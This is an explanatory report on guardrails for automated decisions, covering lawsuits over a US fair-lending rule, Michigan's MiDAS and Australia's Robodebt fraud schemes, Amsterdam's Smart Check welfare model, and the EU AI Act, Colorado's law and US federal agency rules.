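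The federal rule faces two lawsuits. In May 2026, two non-profits and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients including financial institutions, and SolasAI develops software. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. On October 29, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed a second case in federal court in Boston, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC is one of the organisations representing them.

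Large lenders may change little in the meantime, because they operate in many states and could face claims under state law. Some groups representing lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue estimating applicants' race to test their own policies. The rule matters more to a smaller lender that lends only in states without a disparate-impact law. If it adopted Earnest's old scorecard today, a refused applicant who could not prove intent to discriminate would have to persuade a federal court that the CFPB had misread the Act.

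## Welfare fraud checks with and without machine learning

Compared with Earnest's handwritten scorecard, welfare agencies offer a much larger test of how far machine learning explains the need for guardrails. Michigan and Australia used software without machine learning and wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people. Amsterdam later built a machine learning model with nearly every safeguard experts recommend, but dropped it after a trial on real applicants.

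### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. One motive was that the agency was deep in debt after the 2008 recession. Another appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a lawsuit over the system. It says one of the contractors recommended automation because staff thought finding people guilty of fraud was too harsh and were reluctant to do it.

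MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software divided them equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including the eight they spent on benefits.

A mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The software then followed what the court calls "logic trees", which were flowcharts that people had written, unlike the decision trees that a program such as XGBoost fits to data. The software classified anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as having committed intentional fraud. It did the same for anyone who ticked "I needed the money",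 even if they had also said they didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it often contacted people who had stopped claiming long before. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the system kept writing to the same addresses. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system also lacked some of the evidence, because records were lost or corrupted when the agency imported them.

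The penalty for an alleged overpayment of $500 or more was four times that amount, plus interest of 1% a month. One woman who had supposedly received $7,095 too much faced a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

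### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. News reports usually put the error rate at 93%. That figure comes from an early review in which the state cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The table shows the results of the larger final review, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

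| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer started the case, then an investigator took over | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed. People whose findings were reversed could still owe money. According to the agency, most of them had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The quadruple penalty depended on intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish.

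Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of the cases that involved staff, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers cleared people accused because of averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly wages, so some of those cleared may have worked while claiming benefits. But the agency had accused them without evidence of what they earned in the weeks in question.

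The state reversed 44% of the findings in cases that involved investigators, compared with 85% in cases the computer decided alone. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure how much human review helped. Staff could also decide cases by following the same flowcharts as the software, which would check whether the computer had followed its rules but would not correct the rules themselves, which were at fault.

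By early 2019, Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the state's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Compensation for lost homes and ruined credit took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue for damages if the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

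### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia made much the same mistake on a national scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with the annual income employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software usually spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual total.

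Suppose, with simplified rules, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. The software calculates:

- average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
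- supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- supposed debt: A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

The tax records and the arithmetic are accurate. The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs. More accurate data about annual income would not have helped the woman.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful without new legislation. The government conceded this only in November 2019, after it had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund and she had sued in the Federal Court. The court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that she owed the debt.

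In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement for other victims and found that the government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence about young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

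### Burden of proof and appeal as guardrails

An agency that says somebody owes it money normally has to prove it. Both schemes reversed that burden. Michigan treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. In Australia, the agency calculated debts by averaging annual income over 26 fortnights, and people had to find payslips to disprove them. Those payslips were sometimes several years old, from employers that might no longer exist.

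Automation made this far more harmful. Centrelink handled about 20,000 cases a year when staff had to investigate each one. At its peak, Robodebt sent about that many letters a week. Each additional letter cost the government almost nothing but could take the recipient days of searching. The agencies also stood to gain financially. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

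The obvious guardrail is a rule that an agency may not impose a debt or penalty without evidence about the period in question, and that a failure to respond does not count as evidence. Nobody needs to understand the software to apply this rule. Both schemes would have had to stop after asking questions. Some real overpayments would then go uncollected, since Michigan found it difficult to get weekly wage figures from employers. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a fourfold penalty based on a guess.

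A right of appeal is a weaker protection, because people have to know about the decision, understand it and act in time. Teddy Broe missed Michigan's notices because the agency posted them to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as too late. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before the case was resolved. It later withdrew the findings against both men and returned their money. Appeals were also slow. The backlog reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

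A system can make many mistakes even when few people appeal. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The state later reversed 70% of the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it. From 2017, members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The government accepted each loss and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had no published ruling to cite. An appeal system protects more people if the agency has to publish its losses and suspend a rule that tribunals keep rejecting.

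### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. By then, Amsterdam was already developing Smart Check, a machine learning model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated aim was to help applicants as well as the budget, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

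Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's results, but they saw no sign of tampering.

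Caseworkers already flagged suspicious applications for investigators, who could demand bank records or visit a person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would flag the applications instead. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a greater proportion of cases with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

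The model was an explainable boosting machine, based on the readable GA2M that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely stand-ins for them such as postcode.

Amsterdam trained its model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city had no labels for people it had never investigated, the same selective labels problem that bail models face.

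The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte, academics and the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Partly because of the council's comments, the developers removed age and some other inputs. But in March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

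### Reweighting the training data

To test the first version of the model, the city ran it on nearly a year of recent applications. Experts then checked the cases it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

By this measure, the model was biased against foreigners. According to Lighthouse, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, gave the opposite result, as in the COMPAS dispute. It was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for others.

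The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. A common formula is:

weight = (number in the group × share of all cases with the label) ÷ number in the group with the label

Suppose the city has 1,000 past cases, of which 510, or 51%, were worth investigating.

| | Cases | Worth investigating | Weight of those cases | Weight of the other cases |
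|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western nationality | 400 | 240 (60%) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Western nationality | 600 | 270 (45%) | 1.13 | 0.89 |

The first weight, for example, is (400 × 0.51) ÷ 240 = 0.85, so an error on one of those 240 cases adds 0.85 times as much to the loss. After weighting, 51% of each group counts as worth investigating, so an input that merely stands in for nationality does much less to reduce the loss. Nationality does not become an input, and the same formula applies to every new applicant.

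Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. But the method corrects only the characteristic its users choose. Lighthouse found that full-time parents who had done nothing wrong, already more likely to be flagged than other innocent people, became relatively worse off. The weights also leave every mistaken label in place, and they balance only the past cases, with no guarantee of the same balance among next year's applicants.

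### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. An enforcement officer checked each flag before any investigation began, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the project in a public register of government algorithms.

The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

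| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women (by 22%) |

There were probably too many flags because half of the cases the model learned from were worth investigating, so it greatly overestimated how common such cases are among ordinary applicants. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% risk in the training data, and only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, it means a risk of about 9% in practice. Lighthouse concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

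The change in bias is harder to explain. The pilot's applicants may have differed from those in the tests, which is called distribution shift. Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of them and 80 of the men, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about 15% of such pilots. The city would have needed a longer trial to know whether its model was biased against women.

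Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and a longer trial would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

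### What learning added

Michigan and Australia did much more harm without machine learning than Amsterdam did with it. Both governments acted on guesses at great speed and left recipients to prove them wrong. In Amsterdam, a wrong flag could lead to an intrusive investigation and a delayed payment, but several people had to act before anyone lost benefits. If Amsterdam's Smart Check had issued debts automatically, its errors would have been far more serious, even with the same formula.

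Written rules can discriminate too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple rule-based score that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to help check whether students were receiving grants they weren't entitled to. The agency applied it to more than 350,000 students, and it contributed to indirect discrimination. The largest disparity was in a cluster of students who were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents, though neither trait refers explicitly to ethnicity.

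Machine learning added a kind of error that nobody could trace to a rule. A lawyer could point to the step in MiDAS that spread wages over 13 weeks, show why it was wrong and demand its removal. Smart Check was about as readable as learned models get, and anyone with access could see how each of its 15 inputs changed the score. But sex was not one of those inputs, and nobody could tell from the formula alone that the model would wrongly flag more men in testing and more women in the pilot, because that also depended on who applied.

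A written rule needs a legal and factual check before anyone uses it, and a competent check would have stopped both averaging schemes. A learned model needs the same check, followed by repeated measurement on the people it affects. Welfare systems need guardrails even without machine learning, but machine learning made some of those guardrails harder to build.

### Whether Amsterdam's guardrails worked

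Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project shows that guardrails cannot fix a bad idea. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city had done nearly everything that guides to responsible AI recommend, and the model still failed on real applicants. The people it would be used on had asked the city to stop more than a year earlier. Elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

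The register entry gives this criticism some support. Although it marks the model as out of use and was last changed in September 2025, it still contains two claims that the pilot contradicted: that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process, and that it assesses applications better than staff do.

The opposite view is that the guardrails worked. The city decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness, measured both, got bad results and stopped within months. By contrast, MiDAS made automatic findings for 22 months, and Robodebt continued for years after tribunal members began to rule against it.

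The second view is more convincing about the pilot than about the steps before it. The bias test and the reweighting gave officials misplaced confidence, and the consultation did not stop a project that most of the claimants' representatives rejected. The useful protections were a small live trial with measured outcomes and an official willing to act on them. A cheaper project might also have raised its threshold and run longer without consequences for applicants before anyone relied on it.

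Stopping the project did not make the checks fair, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city had found in tests to be more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has repeatedly postponed it. De Zwart would rather see an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Anyone it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

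## The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

Amsterdam chose its own safeguards for Smart Check, but a European city that builds a similar model in a few years will have to adopt most of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, is the fullest attempt so far to turn proposed guardrails into legal duties. It came into force in August 2024, but legislators have since postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

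The Act regulates AI mainly by its use. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. The case for this approach is that a short formula can do serious harm if a court relies on it, while a large neural network that sorts holiday photographs can do little. Checks cost money, so it makes sense to require them where errors hurt people. The case against is that a list of uses misses important details, such as whether a high reoffending score leads to jail or a text reminder.

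### How a system becomes high-risk

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices need this assessment, so a sepsis alarm would probably count as high-risk.

A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list includes judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, assessing whether someone will reoffend, helping judges apply the law and identifying people remotely by their faces. It would cover Smart Check and Detroit's face recognition searches.

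Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or finances. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Pasco County's visits to people whom a program had flagged would be hard to defend under this rule, but a score for someone already convicted would more likely count as high-risk than banned. The word "solely" creates the weakness that Green found in many human-review policies, since a police force could add one more fact and argue that the ban no longer applied.

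A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and the software has only a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment. A program that checks whether a benefit application has all its pages would qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, which rules out credit and reoffending scores. Developers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt, but must document their reasoning and enter the system in a public register. Since a 2026 amendment, the entry no longer has to summarise that reasoning, although regulators can still ask for it.

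The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. It covers systems that infer their outputs, which can include expert systems like MYCIN, but not software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Michigan's flowcharts and Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably fall outside it, despite the harm they did.

### A credit model before it goes on sale

Suppose a company of 30 people in Lisbon builds a model to predict whether applicants for personal loans will miss three payments within two years. It trains the model on 60,000 past loans and plans to sell it to a bank. Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

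The company starts with **risk management**, which continues for as long as the model is in use. This duty addresses dangers that nobody thought to look for, such as the pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthmatics. The company must show that it has identified foreseeable harms, including those from misuse, such as a landlord using the score to choose tenants. It must also set its measures of success before testing. For example, it might decide that the model may wrongly reject at most 20% of reliable applicants in any age group, though the Act itself does not set such a limit.

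**Data governance** addresses proxy labels, unrepresentative records and bias. The company must document where its data came from and what they are supposed to measure. It would have to state that it uses three missed payments as a proxy for being unable to repay, and that the records exclude everyone lenders refused. The developer of the American care-management score would have had to state that it used cost as a proxy for illness, and a colleague might have objected. The data must also suit the place where the model will be used, so data on Portuguese loans may not be enough for a bank in Finland.

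To test for bias, the company may need information on ethnicity or health, which European law normally restricts. The Act allows the company to use this information if other data would not be enough, provided that it limits access and deletes the information once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems. The permission does not help a company whose records never included ethnicity.

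The company must prepare a technical file on the model's design, data and tests, and keep it for ten years. Without this documentation, investigators would be unable to reconstruct what the model did. The model must also record events automatically, so that investigators can trace a bad decision to a particular input and version. The company must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short for a loan model, whose mistakes can take two years to appear.

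The Lisbon company must also give the bank **information for users**, including the model's purpose, accuracy and known limits. For example, it might have to disclose that the model's AUC is 0.78 overall but 0.66 for applicants under 25. Hospitals that bought the first sepsis model saw a good headline AUC but got little warning of how the model would perform on their patients.

The **human oversight** rules are meant to keep people from blindly trusting a model's output. The developer must design the system so that bank staff can understand its limits, override it and stop it. For remote face recognition, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law exempts the police. The rules do not require developers to show that reviewers actually catch errors, although Green would.

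The last of these technical duties, **accuracy and robustness**, addresses distribution shift, feedback loops and deliberate attacks. The model must perform at an "appropriate" level throughout its life. The company could help show that it does by testing the model on more recent loans and on loans from a bank that supplied none of the training data. However, the Act does not specifically require external validation and sets no minimum AUC.

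Once the company is satisfied that the model complies, it signs a declaration saying so, adds the CE mark that European products carry and registers the model in an EU database. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an independent assessor to examine them first, according to the 2026 amendment. Medical devices usually need one under their own rules.

### What the bank and the company do afterwards

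The bank must carry out a **rights impact assessment** before using the model. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* imposes this duty on public authorities and on anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices. The assessment addresses harm that depends on how the model is used locally, which a developer may not foresee. The bank could find, for example, that many of its customers are recent immigrants with short credit histories. It has to describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the model and where people can complain.

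**Monitoring after sale** addresses models that get worse over time. The company must collect evidence on how the model performs at the bank and correct problems. It must also report serious incidents to a regulator, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company that discovered its model had discriminated illegally might have to report it.

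Finally, a refused applicant has a **right to an explanation**. The bank must explain what role the model played and the main elements of the decision. This addresses secret scores and vague refusals. European data protection law already gives similar rights when a machine decides alone, so the new right should be most useful when a loan officer makes the final decision.

The table shows who checks the work.

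| Step | Who carries it out | Outside check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, risk management and data governance | Company | None |
| Accuracy tests, oversight design and technical file | Company | None, though regulators can ask for the file |
| Declaration of conformity | Company | None |
| Rights impact assessment | Bank | The bank notifies a regulator, which does not have to approve it |
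| Monitoring and incident reports | Company, with information from the bank | Not applicable |

Companies therefore assess their own compliance before the first loan decision. The main deterrent is a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher, but whichever is lower for small companies.

### The postponement

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028.

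The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the system. According to the amendment, starting on time would have raised costs too much. Standards matter because the Act's duties are very general. An engineer can learn little from a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, but a standard can specify which tests to run. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is also presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers.

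A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, but the standards committee had yet to publish the standards that companies need by July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission originally proposed that the duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The current start dates would have been the latest possible under that plan. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which make planning easier, but the duties could start before the standards are published.

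In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about how the delay would affect people's rights. The argument about standards is only partly convincing, because the Lisbon company does not need a standard to write down what its label measures, compare errors between groups or keep a record of its tests. Massachusetts required much of this from Earnest in a settlement.

The delay also gives more systems a lasting exemption. If the Lisbon company starts selling its model in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, or to further copies sold after the deadline, unless the design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether refitting a model to new data would count as a significant change. If it does, the rule gives lenders a reason to keep using an outdated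 model.

The Act's rules defining high-risk systems were postponed, so applicants probably cannot use the right to an explanation before December 2027 either, even though the right itself was not postponed.

### Colorado's narrower law

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of such systems and required yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The law never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, and opponents challenged it in federal court. The state's attorney general then promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

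Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez said of the earlier law, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the European delay among the signs of growing concern about overregulation that led to the change.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on November 20.

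Organisations must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. That person can then correct wrong personal data, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. This improves on the policies in Green's survey that left "meaningful" review undefined. But organisations have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

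The law covers more kinds of software than the European one because it applies to any computation that uses personal data to produce something like a score, which would include Earnest's handwritten scorecard. But the law covers fewer uses. It leaves out criminal justice and exempts most hospitals from its main duties, except when they make decisions about jobs or financial assistance.

Colorado's rewritten AI law does not require anyone to test a model for accuracy or bias. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but an applicant who receives a clear explanation may be unable to tell that other groups fare better.

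Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

Businesses still think the timetable is too tight. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after Colorado publishes its final rules. The state has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

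### Rules for American federal agencies

The US government has no equivalent of the AI Act for private companies, but it has rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. PATTERN, the federal prison score, would probably qualify.

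Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems. These rules are closer to the European approach than Colorado's law is, and they took effect sooner. They are also easier to undo, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement and a president can replace the memorandum without Congress, as one did with the 2024 version.

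### Criticisms of the European approach

Cost is the most common complaint. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. But the Act also requires a quality management system, and the supporting study estimated that setting up a new one would cost up to €330,000, which could be more than the Lisbon company earns from its model in a year.

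The original Act already gave small and medium-sized companies a shorter form for the technical file and lower maximum fines. The 2026 amendment extends both to slightly larger companies. It also lets many small and medium-sized companies run a simpler quality system, which only the very smallest could do before. Going much further would be hard to justify, because a company of 30 people can sell a model that a bank uses on a million applicants.

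Critics also say the categories are vague. It is hard to predict which tasks a regulator will consider "narrow" or which risks "significant", and the amendment lists late guidance among the reasons for the delay. The boundaries can also seem arbitrary. Annex III covers decisions about eligibility for health care when they are made by or for a public authority, so it might not cover a private hospital's care-management score. A general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain may also fall outside the high-risk rules if its developer does not intend it for medical use.

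The Commission can add uses to the list only if they fall within the list's eight broad areas and are as risky as those already on it. A list is still easier to apply than a general test of harm. The Lisbon company can tell in a few minutes that its model is high-risk, but under a duty of reasonable care it might have to guess until a court ruled.

Another objection is that existing law already covers much of this. Banks have financial supervisors, medical devices have their own safety rules, and data protection law applies to nearly every system that scores people. The European Union replies that the Act adds protection against problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This answer is good for proxy labels, which a conventional safety check could easily miss, but weaker where two laws require nearly the same document. The amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their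 data protection assessments. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify which duties product makers can skip because other laws protect people equally well.

The most serious criticism is that the Act could produce paperwork without making systems safer. Smart Check went through many checks similar to those the Act requires and still failed on real applicants. The Act allows trials in real-world conditions but does not require them, so a city could comply without running the kind of pilot that exposed Smart Check's fault.

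Paperwork can still help people outside the organisation find errors. An investigator with the Lisbon company's technical file could see which applicants were missing from its data, repeat its tests and compare the results with what happened at the bank. But regulators need staff to read the files, and some countries were late in setting up the authorities that would employ those staff.
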